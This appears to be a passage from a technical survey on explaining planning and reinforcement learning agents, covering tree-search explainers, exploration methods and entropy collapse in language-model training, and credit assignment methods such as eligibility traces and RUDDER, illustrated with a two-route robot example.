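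The researchers wrote 620 questions with reference answers and scored the responses with FactCC, an automatic measure of factual consistency. On a single attempt, the system scored 72% with a GPT model and 68% with Llama 3.1. Without the framework, GPT-4o scored 42% and Llama 3.1 scored 26%. The logic helps, but more than a quarter of the answers still failed the check. The language model may misinterpret the question, so the code correctly answers a question the user didn't ask, or it may distort the result when writing it up.

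*LogiEx* (2026) describes a fuller system of this kind for transit planning, in which a "what if" question can start a new search under the conditions the user asks about. Practitioners preferred its explanations to the alternatives. It also reports an improvement of up to 7.9 times in semantic similarity. The 2025 paper reports the same ratio, based on a rise from about 12% to 97.5% with Llama 3.1. This figure is less useful than its size suggests, because the measure, BERTScore, compares an answer's meaning with that of a reference text, and an answer with one wrong number can still score very high.

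### Letting a language model read the tree

To set up a logic-based explainer, someone has to define the question types, variables and scoring functions, and may have to revise them when the planning problem changes. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia et al., 2026) tries to avoid this work by having a language model interpret the question and explain the tree's statistics directly. If the tree has too little evidence about an action, the system runs more simulations from the relevant state before answering.

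They tested it on FrozenLake, a small grid where an agent crosses slippery ice to reach a goal and often slides in an unintended direction. The test had 21 questions, each paired with a saved tree.

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Identify the type of question | 18 of 21 |
| Identify the state in question | 20 of 21 |
| Identify the action in question | 15 of 21 |
| Identify the path in question | 19 of 21 |
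| Decide whether the tree holds enough evidence | 21 of 21 |

The perfect score in the last row is for a decision made by hand-written rules with a person involved, not by the language model. The weakest result, for identifying the action, matters a great deal because a mistake there gives the engineer an answer about the wrong action. Lu and colleagues did not evaluate the extra simulations separately.

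They also checked whether each answer mentioned the key facts. According to their table, 16 of the 21 answers named the agent's decision (15 according to the accompanying text), 19 mentioned risk, and 15 passed every check. With so few questions, none of these figures is precise. A larger problem is that an answer could pass the checks even if what it said about risk was wrong.

The paper's sample answer, which explains why the agent chose to go left, gives two different risk rates for going down. The first paragraph to mention the rate gives it as 34.1% and calls it high enough to reject going down, but the next paragraph gives it as 78.4%.

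| Action | Risk rate in the argument | Risk rate in the list of data | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (chosen) | None given | 58.4% | −0.733 |
| Down | 34.1% | 78.4% | −0.789 |
| Right | 60.0% | 60.0% | −0.761 |

The difference matters because, if 34.1% were right, going down would be the least risky of the three actions, and the explanation's main reason for rejecting it would be false. The answer also says going left had the highest average of all the actions, but it gives no figure for going up. Lu and colleagues discuss the missing action and the answer's length, but not the conflicting risk rates.

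The logic-based systems currently have much better evidence, from hundreds of questions rather than the 21 used for the direct approach, and their code computes the figures before a language model sees them. The direct approach is easier to move to a new problem, and a simple program would remove its worst fault by looking up every number from the answer in the saved tree and rejecting the answer if one did not match. Checking the reasoning would still be harder.

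### What people find useful

The explainers described so far differ in how much of the search's statistics they show. In *Explainable Search*, Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023) asked people which kinds of information they found useful. The study used SameGame, a puzzle in which a player removes groups of coloured blocks and earns more points for larger groups. Twenty-two people at universities answered the questionnaire. Eighteen rated themselves as experts in AI, and 17 were new to the game.

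The researchers wrote nine types of explanation for moves chosen by MCTS. Some used statistics from the search, such as a move's best score and how often the search had evaluated it. Others used features of the position, such as the size of the groups that a move would create, and the rest combined both. Explanations of each kind covered either the chosen move alone, that move and its alternatives, or the sequence of moves expected to follow. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 5.

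| Content of the explanation | Easy to understand | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Search statistics | 3.48 | 2.47 |
| Features of the position | 4.06 | 3.79 |
| Both | 3.70 | 3.50 |

Explanations that gave only statistics about the chosen move received the lowest usefulness rating, 2.05. The highest-rated explanations, at 4.00, combined statistics with features and compared the move with its alternatives. A player can learn very little from a number such as "3,307,849 evaluations" without the figures for the other moves.

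Engineers who have to decide whether a search ran for long enough still need statistics such as visit counts. Sironi and colleagues defined a useful explanation as one that helps someone make better decisions or carry out an action, and most of their participants barely knew the puzzle they were looking at. A remark about large groups of blocks helps someone in that position. Each type of explanation also came with a different board, which may account for some of the differences in the ratings.

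Explanations built from a move's good features may also be unfaithful to the algorithm, because MCTS chooses moves by the scores of its simulations and does not compare lists of features. Such an explanation can be true of a move and popular with readers without giving the reason for the choice. A remark about group size does have some connection with the algorithm, since this version favoured large groups when it played out its simulations.

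Sironi and colleagues also included a deliberately wrong explanation, in which they gave bad features of the position as reasons for the recommended move and good features as reasons against an alternative. Participants still rated it 3.55 for understanding and 3.45 for usefulness, well above the 2.47 for accurate search statistics. The researchers suspect that its length made it look thorough and distracted people from checking it. This was a single example with 22 readers, most of them experts in AI, but it is a good reason not to rely on ratings alone. The study of 82 people also relied on ratings.

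### Why "why not?" is the hardest question

MCTS saves time by neglecting actions that look poor, so it usually has the least evidence about the actions it rejected, which are the ones people ask "why not?" about. Sironi and colleagues warn that the search may not visit these moves often enough to support a reliable explanation, and suggest studying the trade-off between better answers and search performance.

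The two-route example shows how bad the evidence can be. Suppose the probability of a fall is only 0.05, so the short route is worth 7 and is the better choice. If the first simulated trip on the short route ends in a fall, that route's average is −12. With C = 2, the second term of the formula would not make up the difference until the search had run more than 10³⁵ simulations. In practice, however long the engineer lets it run, the tree will contain one visit to the short route and thousands to the safe one. With C at about 28, the search would return to the short route on its seventh simulation.

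An explainer could then accurately answer "why not the short route?" with "The short route has an average return of −12", but that average is almost no evidence of how good the route is. The explainer should at least add that the figure comes from a single trip.

Besides bad luck, a search can neglect a good action because the first simulations of an action mostly continue with random moves. These simulations underestimate any action that pays off only if the agent follows it up correctly. More visits would correct the estimate, but the search doesn't give them to an action it neglects.

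A search can be right to neglect an action even when the reason is missing from its tree. In *Explainable Search*, which predates the SameGame study of the same name, Baier and Kaisers give the example of a chess student who asks why the program suggested such a timid move. The student could capture the enemy queen, but that would lead to a disastrous exchange, which a program guided by strong chess knowledge may never have examined. The best explanation would be the exchange, which the program has to work out after the student asks.

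This is why several of the systems run more simulations before they answer. The explainer of An and colleagues and the system of Lu and colleagues both find the neglected action in the tree and continue the search from there, and "think about" has the same purpose. In the example with a fall probability of 0.05, the short route leads by only 1, and reducing the standard error of its average to 0.5 would take about 76 trips. That is little computation for one question, but it could take too long if a dispatcher asks about ten vehicles while a passenger is waiting.

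The new simulations show whether the rejected action is good, but the reason for the original decision is still whatever the search had found by then. If the extra trips show that the short route is worth 7, an honest explanation has to include both that the planner rejected the route because its only simulated trip ended in a fall and that further simulation shows the route is better. An explainer that adds the new visits to the old tree without keeping the original counts destroys the evidence of why the planner rejected the route. Baier and Kaisers also caution against judging the search by hindsight, since it may have used its limited time sensibly even if the user's suggestion turns out to be better.

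When a trained network guides the search, as in AlphaZero, the search may never try an action because the network gave it a low rating. The tree then shows that the action had no visits, but an engineer has to examine the network to find out why.

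## How can an agent's exploration during training be explained?

Monte Carlo tree search explores in simulation, so a bad choice only wastes computing time. A reinforcement learning agent explores by acting, and its final policy depends on what it tried. If the agent never tried an action or a similar one, it has no evidence for preferring that action. So an engineer who asks why the robot takes the short route needs to know how often it took the safe one during training.

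Suppose a robot in training usually takes the short route but picks a route at random 10% of the time. Half of the random picks are the short route, so it takes the safe route in 5% of episodes, or about 50 times in 1,000. That is plenty to estimate the safe route's return, because it is 6 every time.

Without the random picks, the robot might never try the safe route. Suppose its estimates for both routes start at 0, it takes the short route first, and it then always takes the route with the higher estimate, staying on the short route if they tie. It will try the safe route only if early falls bring the short route's average below 0. In about 57% of training runs this never happens, and the robot keeps taking the worse route because it has no results from the safe one to compare.

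Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with a similar problem to play a version of Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river to reach lily pads. They raised the penalty for dying in the river from 200 to 10,000 and started the agent's estimates at 0. Other agents' estimates started at 5,000, the reward for reaching a lily pad. In 2,000 test games, the agent never died in the river and never reached a lily pad. The researchers changed both settings at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

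### Reasons for trying an action

The explanation for an unusual action depends on the exploration method. In the table, Q(a) is the estimated value of action a, n(a) is the number of times the agent has tried it, and N is the total number of tries across all actions. The engineer sets ε, α, C, β and η.

| Method | Rule | Reason for an exploratory action |
|---|---|---|
| Random deviation | With probability ε, pick any action at random | Chance |
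| Entropy bonus | Maximise return + αH, where H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a) | The training objective rewards a spread of choices |
| Optimism | Take the action with the highest Q(a) + C√(ln N / n(a)) | The action could be much better than its average |
| Posterior sampling | Draw one plausible model of the problem and take the best action in it | The action is best in the model drawn |
| Visit counts | Add β/√n(a) to the reward | The agent has rarely tried the action |
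| Prediction error | Add η × (prediction error)² to the reward | The agent predicted the result badly |

If an agent deviates at random, an explanation that gave the action a purpose would be false. Random deviation also rarely produces a long series of unusual actions. If each of the safe route's four moves were an unusual choice with a 5% chance, the robot would complete the route about once in 160,000 attempts.

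Entropy, H in the table, measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. It is 0 for a robot that always takes the same route and about 0.69 for one that takes each of two routes half the time. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2023) use an entropy bonus in *Advantage Actor-Critic with Reasoner* to keep a policy from settling too early on a poor choice. The bonus can also affect the finished policy. With α = 1, the best policy for the two-route example takes the short route about 12% of the time, even if the robot has learned that the routes are worth 4 and 6. An engineer who sees those trips should check α before looking for an error in the values.

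Optimistic exploration uses the same formula as tree search. A simpler version starts every estimate high. If the robot starts both routes at 10, its first trip on the short route earns 8 or −12, both below 10, so it tries the safe route next. It then goes back to the short route only while that route's average is above 6. Since the average approaches 4 over many trips, the robot eventually settles on the safe route.

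In posterior sampling, the agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models and draws one to plan with in each episode. Suppose the robot knows the rewards but not the probability of a fall, and at first treats every probability as equally likely. The short route is better if the probability of a fall is below 0.1. After four trips without a fall, the robot has a 41% chance of drawing a probability that low and taking the short route in the next episode. After 20 trips with four falls, the chance is about 5%. If the robot then takes the short route, it does so because it drew a low probability, for example 0.04. An engineer can recover that value only if the program logged the draw.

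Visit counts work well when an agent returns to the same states often. A robot with a camera almost never sees the same image twice, so nearly every state would count as new. Designers can instead train a network to make a prediction about each state and treat a large error as a sign of novelty. As the agent gains experience, the errors should shrink and the bonus should fade.

### How noise can attract an agent

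A prediction-error bonus doesn't fade when the agent tries to predict something random. The standard example is a television that changes channel at random. The agent may stop and watch it indefinitely, because it can never learn to predict the next picture. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

In the two-route example, the fall is a source of noise. Suppose the robot predicts whether it will fall, with 1 for a fall and 0 for an arrival. Its best prediction on the short route is 0.2, which leaves an average squared error of 0.16 however many trips it makes. On the safe route, the error drops to 0. If the engineer sets η to 20, the short route earns a permanent bonus of 3.2, which raises its value from 4 to 7.2. The robot will then prefer it to the safe route, which has a value of 6, because it can't predict whether it will fall on the short one.

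The agent needs to distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more experience can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment. One way to do this is to reward the agent for improvement in its predictions instead of for prediction error, since predictions of a random event don't keep improving. Another is to train several networks and reward the agent when their predictions disagree. With enough data, all the networks should predict 0.2 for the short route, and the bonus should disappear.

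### Recording where training went

The simplest explanation of exploration is a record of what the agent tried and when. For a robot in a building, an engineer can draw a map for each stage of training, coloured by how often the robot visited each place. The timing matters because early experience may be out of date. The table shows three training logs for robots that all ended up taking the short route.

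| Trips on the safe route during training | Likely reason for the robot's choice | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | It had nothing to compare the short route with | Explore more |
| 50, all before engineers fixed a fault that made the robot stall on long trips | Its estimate for the safe route is out of date | Explore the safe route again |
| 500, with an average return of 6, against 7 for the short route | The training simulator has too few falls | Correct the simulator |

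Sequeira and Gervasio's method starts from such records. It counts how often the agent visits each state, takes each action there and reaches each next state, and combines the counts with the agent's value estimates. From these data it extracts "interestingness elements", which are situations that might help a person understand the agent:

- frequent and infrequent situations
- situations in which the agent's choices are consistent or varied
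- situations that the agent values at least as highly, or no more highly, than all the situations that can follow
- likely sequences of actions from a low-value situation to a high-value one

An agent may rarely encounter a situation because it has not explored enough, because it learned to avoid the situation after a bad experience, or because the situation is uncommon. The count alone doesn't show which of these is the cause.

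Sequeira and Gervasio measure how varied an agent's choices are by dividing the entropy of those choices by its maximum, giving a number from 0 to 1. They calculate it from the agent's whole history because that can reveal situations that were hard to learn. But a history mixes old exploration with current behaviour. If the robot tried each of two routes 500 times and then took the safe route 1,000 times in a row, its history would score 0.81 and its current policy 0, so an engineer shouldn't read the 0.81 as present uncertainty.

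To test the elements, the researchers showed 77 participants short video clips, chosen by different elements, of three Frogger agents and analysed their answers. Clips of rare situations alone were misleading. For one agent, participants' views of where it needed practice differed from where it died by 0.75, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the largest possible difference). With a mixture of frequent and rare situations, the difference was 0.04. All the clips came from games played after training, to exclude mistakes caused by exploration. The study therefore shows that visit counts can help people judge a trained agent, but not that they help people understand how it explored.

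*Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) directly plots how agents explore as they learn to attack simulated computer networks. One agent reduced its share of random actions from 90% to 1%, while the other raised its share from 0.1% to 90%. The first discovered more of the network's nodes early on, and in the smaller networks it soon earned more reward. Such plots let an engineer see whether an agent failed to find a target or found it but failed to use it. The reward comparison is less informative because the second agent was acting mostly at random by the end.

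### Separating the reward from the bonus

Exploration bonuses make an agent's values harder to interpret, because one number can combine the task reward with the bonus. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes charts that divide an agent's reward into meaningful parts and show a value for each. An engineer could use the same method to separate the task reward from the exploration bonus. Suppose the robot, early in training, has made four lucky trips on the short route and one on the safe route, with a bonus of 10/√n for each route.

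| Route | Value from the task | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Safe | 6 | 10 | 16 |

The robot takes the safe route only because of the bonus, but from the totals alone, an engineer might conclude that it had already learned that the safe route was better. The same display can also expose the noisy-TV problem, since a bonus that stays high after thousands of visits suggests that the agent is trying to predict noise. Milani and colleagues note that the designer has to divide the reward before training begins, so an engineer can't add the breakdown after an agent has misbehaved.

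Other tools display uncertainty. *Interactive Explanations* (2021) describes a system that shows how safe or unsafe an action is in a given state and lets the user correct the figure. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) presents a debugging tool that plots signals during training, including the entropy of the states the agent visits, and warns about high epistemic uncertainty. Developers who tried it found the warnings useful for locating faults, and one said the plots could help even when a warning was a false alarm. These opinions concern the tool as a whole and don't show whether engineers understood the agent's exploration.

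### A gap in the research

Three surveys of explainable reinforcement learning do not treat exploration as a subject in its own right, though some of the papers they cover may touch on it. Milani and colleagues reviewed 49 papers and included a category for the learning process, but it covers models of the environment, rewards divided into parts and influential training experiences. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods by whether they explain the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task. Saulières's survey also has no main category for exploration.

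In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021), Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz said they knew of no system that explained how an agent's internal motivations, such as curiosity bonuses, changed its goals. Researchers had been building agents with such motivations for two decades by then.

Newer work has only partly filled the gap. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) uses logical rules to track a policy as it develops. In a simulated warehouse, the rules stabilised before the agents' rewards did. This shows when the agents' behaviour became regular, but doesn't explain why they tried particular actions.

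Guo and colleagues come closer by training an extra network to label the purpose of each action in Super Mario Bros. The labels depend on whether the action changed the screen more than average and whether it brought an above-average gain. The gain combines the reward with the rise in the agent's estimate of future reward.

| | Large gain | Small gain |
|---|---|---|
| Large change | Breakout | Prospect |
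| Small change | Self-improvement | Hovering |

"Prospect" is meant to include exploration that might be useful later. But the label depends on what the action did, not how the agent chose it, so a random action and one chosen for its long-term value can get the same label. The researchers also assume that every action is rational, but random deviations are not. When they made the learning algorithm explore more, the share of "Breakout" fell and the share of "Hovering" rose, so the labels respond to exploration. Still, an engineer should not treat any one label as the reason for an action.

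### Exploring and exploiting in Bayesian optimisation

One of the clearest explanations of exploratory choices comes from work on Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best settings of something that takes a lot of time or money to test. Like a reinforcement learning agent, the optimiser has to balance exploration against exploitation (using what already seems to work). Bayesian optimisation is not full reinforcement learning, because a test doesn't change the state in which the next one begins, and there is no delayed reward to assign to earlier actions.

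After each test, the optimiser updates a statistical model that predicts the cost μ of any settings, with uncertainty σ. It then tests the settings with the lowest μ − λσ. A larger λ makes it explore more.

Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration*, divide this score among the settings. A Shapley value is a contributor's fair share of a total, calculated by averaging what it adds to every possible combination of the other contributors. Shapley values are linear, so the share φ of setting j splits into two parts:

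φⱼ(μ − λσ) = φⱼ(μ) − λφⱼ(σ)

The predicted-cost part of an optimiser's score reflects exploitation, and the uncertainty part reflects exploration. Suppose an optimiser is tuning a robot's speed and grip, and its latest proposal scores 10 below the average, where lower is better. Speed might account for −7 of this, with −6 from predicted cost and −1 from uncertainty. Grip might account for −3, with +1 from predicted cost and −4 from uncertainty. In that case, the optimiser chose the speed mainly for its low predicted cost and the grip because its effect was uncertain.

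The researchers first tested the method on a mathematical function with four settings, each designed to have more influence than the one before. The shares rose in the same order. With λ = 10, exploration dominated at first and exploitation later, as expected from the formula. In a second test, they used a version of the score that also penalises noise. The method correctly showed that one setting mattered mainly for the predicted cost and the other mainly for avoiding noise, a distinction that an agent caught by the noisy-TV problem does not make.

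They then tested whether the explanations could improve collaboration, using data from 15 people who had worn a soft robotic suit that supports the back. Each person had compared pairs of settings while lifting a 2 kg load, and the researchers used these preferences to simulate how satisfied the person would be with any settings. In the experiment, a second optimiser took the place of a human collaborator, starting with 90 data points when the main one had three.

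The simulated human could replace the main optimiser's proposals. In the team that used Shapley values, it did so when the balance between the two settings' exploitation shares differed from its own usual balance by more than a factor of two. The researchers compared this team with the optimiser alone, the simulated human alone, a team in which the human stepped in at every second test, and a team that compared the settings themselves instead of their Shapley values. They ran 40 simulations of ten tests for each wearer. The Shapley team found better settings than all four alternatives for all 15 wearers, and its lead was statistically significant for 10 of them.

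The team that compared only the settings did worse, which is good evidence that the exploitation shares contain useful information. It is weak evidence that people would benefit, because the simulated human used a fixed formula to decide when to step in. The advantage also depended on how much the simulated human knew at the start. When Rodemann and colleagues drastically reduced that knowledge, all three teams did worse than the optimiser alone.

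### How language models lose variety

Engineers now measure exploration most closely when they train language models to reason. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the text so far is the state. Usually, a program checks the final result, such as the answer to a math problem, and gives a reward if it is correct. The model explores by sampling tokens from its policy, so engineers measure exploration by the policy's entropy, averaged over tokens.

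Without countermeasures, entropy usually collapses. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found this across many training runs. A 2025 blog summary of the same title reports that they trained 11 models from four families. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gains. The researchers fitted the relation between performance R and entropy H with the formula

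R = −a eᴴ + b

where a and b are constants estimated from the run. The quantity eᴴ is roughly the number of tokens the model is effectively choosing between. When H reaches 0, only one choice remains and performance can't rise above b − a.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent, trained to search for information, whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 updates. Interpreted as an effective number of choices, this is a drop from about 1.21 to 1.07. The paper recommends logging entropy from the first update, which takes two lines of code.

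Cui and colleagues also explain why entropy falls. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage, which are those that led to a better result than expected. This makes the policy more concentrated if the token was already likely, and more varied if it was rare. For example, if the robot takes the short route 90% of the time, the entropy is 0.33. A success on the short route might raise its share to 95% and lower the entropy to 0.20, whereas a success on the safe route might reduce the short route's share to 80% and raise the entropy to 0.50. Entropy falls because successful tokens are mostly ones the model already favoured.

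The formal version of this explanation uses the covariance between a token's probability and the change that training makes to its score. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) tested it on 44 intervals between saved checkpoints from 11 runs. The covariance correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of them, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. The test excluded failed runs, the ones an engineer would most want to explain.

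Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, instead identify tokens with a positive advantage as the main cause of collapse. The two explanations overlap but suggest different fixes. Giving all these tokens less weight would slow the collapse, but it would also reduce the weight of the rare successes that increase variety.

An experiment by Jin and colleagues shows why those rare successes matter. Their training method, GRPO, normally stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by 20% in one round. This limit mostly affects rare tokens, since a token at 90% has little room to grow anyway. When the researchers raised the limit to 28%, entropy rose instead of collapsing. An engineer who knows how the limit works could have predicted this result, which is hard to guess from the model's answers alone.

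### Which tokens matter

Most tokens involve little choice. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) describes training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Performance on six benchmarks stayed the same or improved, while training on the other 80% greatly reduced overall entropy. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that high entropy tends to accompany pivotal tokens, moments when the model reflects on its work, and rare behaviours. At these points, a different token could change the course of the answer.

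The evidence for rewarding high-entropy tokens is mixed. *Reasoning with Exploration* proposes adding an entropy term to each token's advantage, and reports longer and deeper reasoning. But *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that such bonuses often fail to prevent entropy collapse, because they strengthen learning on high-entropy tokens and so make entropy change faster. It also cites evidence that sampling more randomly delays the collapse without stopping it.

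The tokens that drive the change in entropy may also differ between successful and failed attempts. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the tokens with the largest effect, roughly the top 1%, accounted for 5–18% of the entropy-lowering covariance in successful attempts and 70–99% in failed ones. However, these percentages may overstate how concentrated the effect is, because for one training method so many tokens tied that the "top 1%" included nearly 60% of tokens.

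### Does better performance require less entropy?

Cui and colleagues conclude from their formula that models trade entropy for performance. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives a formula of the same form, but only under particular conditions, including a specific learning-rate schedule.

Jin and colleagues found that the trade is avoidable. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting level. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition kept improving and overtook that of a model trained without the bonus. The ceiling in the formula therefore isn't a general limit on what training can achieve, though this result doesn't refute the original measurements, which came from runs without entropy control.

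Cui and colleagues' remedies support the same conclusion. Both limit how much training can change the model's behaviour on the tokens with the highest covariance, while the other tokens train as usual. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running their method, the better remedy kept entropy more than ten times higher than the level at which it settled under ordinary training. Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model.

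More entropy is not always better. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that simply adding entropy to the training objective can make entropy explode and destabilize the policy. Jin and colleagues found that the link between entropy and performance depends on the task. During mathematics training, entropy's correlation with performance was −0.89 on a programming benchmark, +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark, and weak on most others. Training also made the model more confident in both correct and incorrect answers, so low entropy doesn't show that an answer is right.

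*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes a model that explored more after reinforcement learning. The evidence was statistics on the model's behaviour and a language model's comparison of 30 pairs of attempts from before and after training. An agent can investigate more before it acts while choosing each token with more certainty, so this finding is compatible with the reports of collapse.

The same difference limits what entropy can explain. A model that words one solution in a hundred ways has high entropy but has found only one solution. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that counts final answers instead of measuring the spread of tokens, and gives a bonus for answers the model has rarely produced. An entropy of 0 is also ambiguous, because it describes both a robot that tried both routes many times and settled on the safe one and a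 robot that never left the short route. An engineer needs the record of what each robot tried to tell them apart.

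## How can credit assignment be explained?

A robot can try both routes many times and still prefer the worse one, because it also has to work out which of its actions led to each reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces this problem to Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 about distributing the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. In the two-route example, the robot receives a reward of 10 on its last move, but its only real choice comes at the start, so credit assignment has to connect the reward to that first choice.

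Pignatelli and colleagues find that researchers agree on this informal idea but have no settled mathematical definition of credit. Most algorithms use an action's value as a stand-in, which can mislead. The last move of the safe route has a value of 9, the highest in the whole problem, yet the robot has nothing else to do at that point, so the move deserves no particular credit. A better measure is the advantage,

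A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the value of the state under the agent's current policy. The last move's advantage is 0. If the robot picks each route half the time, the start has a value of 5, so the safe route has an advantage of +1 and the short route −1. The robot doesn't know these numbers at first. It has to estimate them from its trips, and its method of estimating can explain a bad choice.

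### From the last move back to the first choice

The return from a state is the next reward plus the return from the state that follows. The same holds on average, so V(s) should equal the average of r + γV(s′), where r is the reward for the move and s′ is the next state. After each move, the agent can compare the two sides and shift its estimate part of the way:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

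The difference δ is the temporal-difference error, and α is the step size. Researchers call this a one-step update because it uses information from only one move ahead.

Suppose every value starts at 0, α is 0.5 and there is no discount. The table shows the robot's estimates after successive trips on the safe route. The "start" column shows the value of choosing that route.

| Safe trips so far | At the start | After 1 move | After 2 moves | After 3 moves |
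|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 6.75 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −0.25 | 3.625 | 7.875 |
| 4 | −1.375 | 1.188 | 5.25 | 8.438 |
| 5 | −0.594 | 2.719 | 6.344 | 8.719 |
| 6 | 0.563 | 4.031 | 7.031 | 8.859 |
| 7 | 1.797 | 5.031 | 7.445 | 8.930 |
| True value | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

On the first trip, the reward for reaching the goal raises only the value of the last state before it. Each later trip spreads the reward's effect back by one more state. For the first three trips, the robot learns only the penalty of 1 for moving when it updates the value of the safe route at the start state, so its estimate for that route falls after each trip even though it reaches the goal.

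The short route has only two moves, so two successful trips raise its value at the start to 1.5. After those two trips and six on the safe route, the robot still chooses the short route, because the safe route's value is only 0.563. The safe route's value becomes the higher one on its seventh trip, but seven trips could take about 140 episodes if the robot tries that route only 5% of the time. An engineer can see from this table that the rewards and the model are fine, and that the reward for arriving has not yet fully reached the start.

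A penalty reaches the start just as slowly as a reward does. If the second short trip had ended in a fall, the value at the start would still have risen to 1.5, because the update there uses the halfway state's value from the trip before. The short route would therefore have had a higher value just after the robot's first fall than before it. The fall would have lowered the halfway state's value to −3.25, and the start's value would have dropped to −1.375 only on the next trip.

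A full-return update avoids the delay. The robot waits until the episode ends and then moves each estimate towards the return it received. A single safe trip immediately gives the safe route a value of 0.5 × 6 = 3. However, two lucky trips give the short route a value of 4 and then 6, so this robot may also prefer the short route, now because of luck. More safe trips won't correct this, since the safe route's estimate approaches 6 from below, but one fall would lower the short route's estimate from 6 to −3. With full returns, the engineer should use a smaller step size so that a few trips have less effect.

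Eligibility traces give a range of updates between these two. The agent keeps a mark on every state it has visited in the episode, and each new error δ changes the values of all the marked states in proportion to their marks. A mark starts at 1 and is multiplied by γλ with each move, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. After one safe trip, the value of the start state is 0.5 × (−1 − λ − λ² + 9λ³).

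| λ | Value of the safe route after one trip |
|---|---|
| 0 (one-step update) | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.31 |
| 0.9 | 1.93 |
| 1 (full return) | 3 |

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) uses the same weighted sum to estimate advantages:

Â = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

PPO, a widely used method for training policies, calculates its advantages this way. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) places all of these methods on one scale, "backup depth", which is how far back each update carries a reward. Zhang's survey of credit assignment in language-model training, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), describes the choice of λ as a compromise. Low values rely on the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong, while high values rely on the results of whole episodes, which may be due to luck.

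An engineer can easily confuse λ with the discount factor γ, since lowering either can make the robot take the short route. Lowering γ changes which route is best, while lowering λ only delays the robot's discovery of the best route. More training can therefore make up for a low λ but not a low γ.

### Dividing up the return

The value table works for five states. For an agent with millions, an engineer needs some other way to see which actions received credit. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a separate network with a memory to predict an episode's return from the states and actions so far. The credit for an action is the change it makes to the prediction:

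cₜ = R̂(up to step t) − R̂(up to step t − 1)

The learning algorithm then uses these credits in place of the original rewards. If the predicted return differs from the actual one, RUDDER adds a correction at the end so that the total reward stays the same.

Suppose the two-route robot receives its whole return at the end of the episode and picks each route half the time. A perfect predictor would start at 5 and divide the returns like this:

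| Trip | Prediction before moving | Choice of route | Later moves | Correction at the end | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, arrives | 5 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Short, arrives | 5 | −1 | 0 | +4 | 8 |
| Short, falls | 5 | −1 | 0 | −16 | −12 |

This is a very good explanation because the choice of the short route gets the same −1 whether or not the robot falls, and luck has a separate column.

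Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on three small tasks designed to be hard for other algorithms. In one, an agent on a grid can run from a bomb, getting a small reward for each step away, or walk towards it and try to defuse it. Defusing brings a reward of 1,000 half the time, but only at the end. RUDDER learned the task significantly faster than Monte Carlo tree search, learning from full returns, and one-step learning with traces at every delay they tried, and its advantage grew with the delay.

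RUDDER's results on 52 Atari games were closer. PPO with RUDDER got higher final scores than PPO alone in 29 games and lower ones in 23. The gains were clearest in four games chosen for their long delays. In one of these, Bowling, the score arrives long after the throw, and RUDDER moved the reward back to the actions that steered the ball.

The credits are sometimes wrong. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that errors in the predictions can produce spurious rewards. The network may also predict the return from a late state without crediting the action that caused it. If a robot needs a key, for example, the network can predict success from the robot holding one and give no credit to picking it up. RUDDER reduces this problem by giving the network mainly the changes between steps as input.

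Training can succeed even when the credits are wrong. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that any division of the return leaves the best policy the same, provided the total for each episode does not change. An agent that plays well may therefore have learned from credits that misidentify the key action, and those credits would mislead an engineer who used them to explain its behavior.

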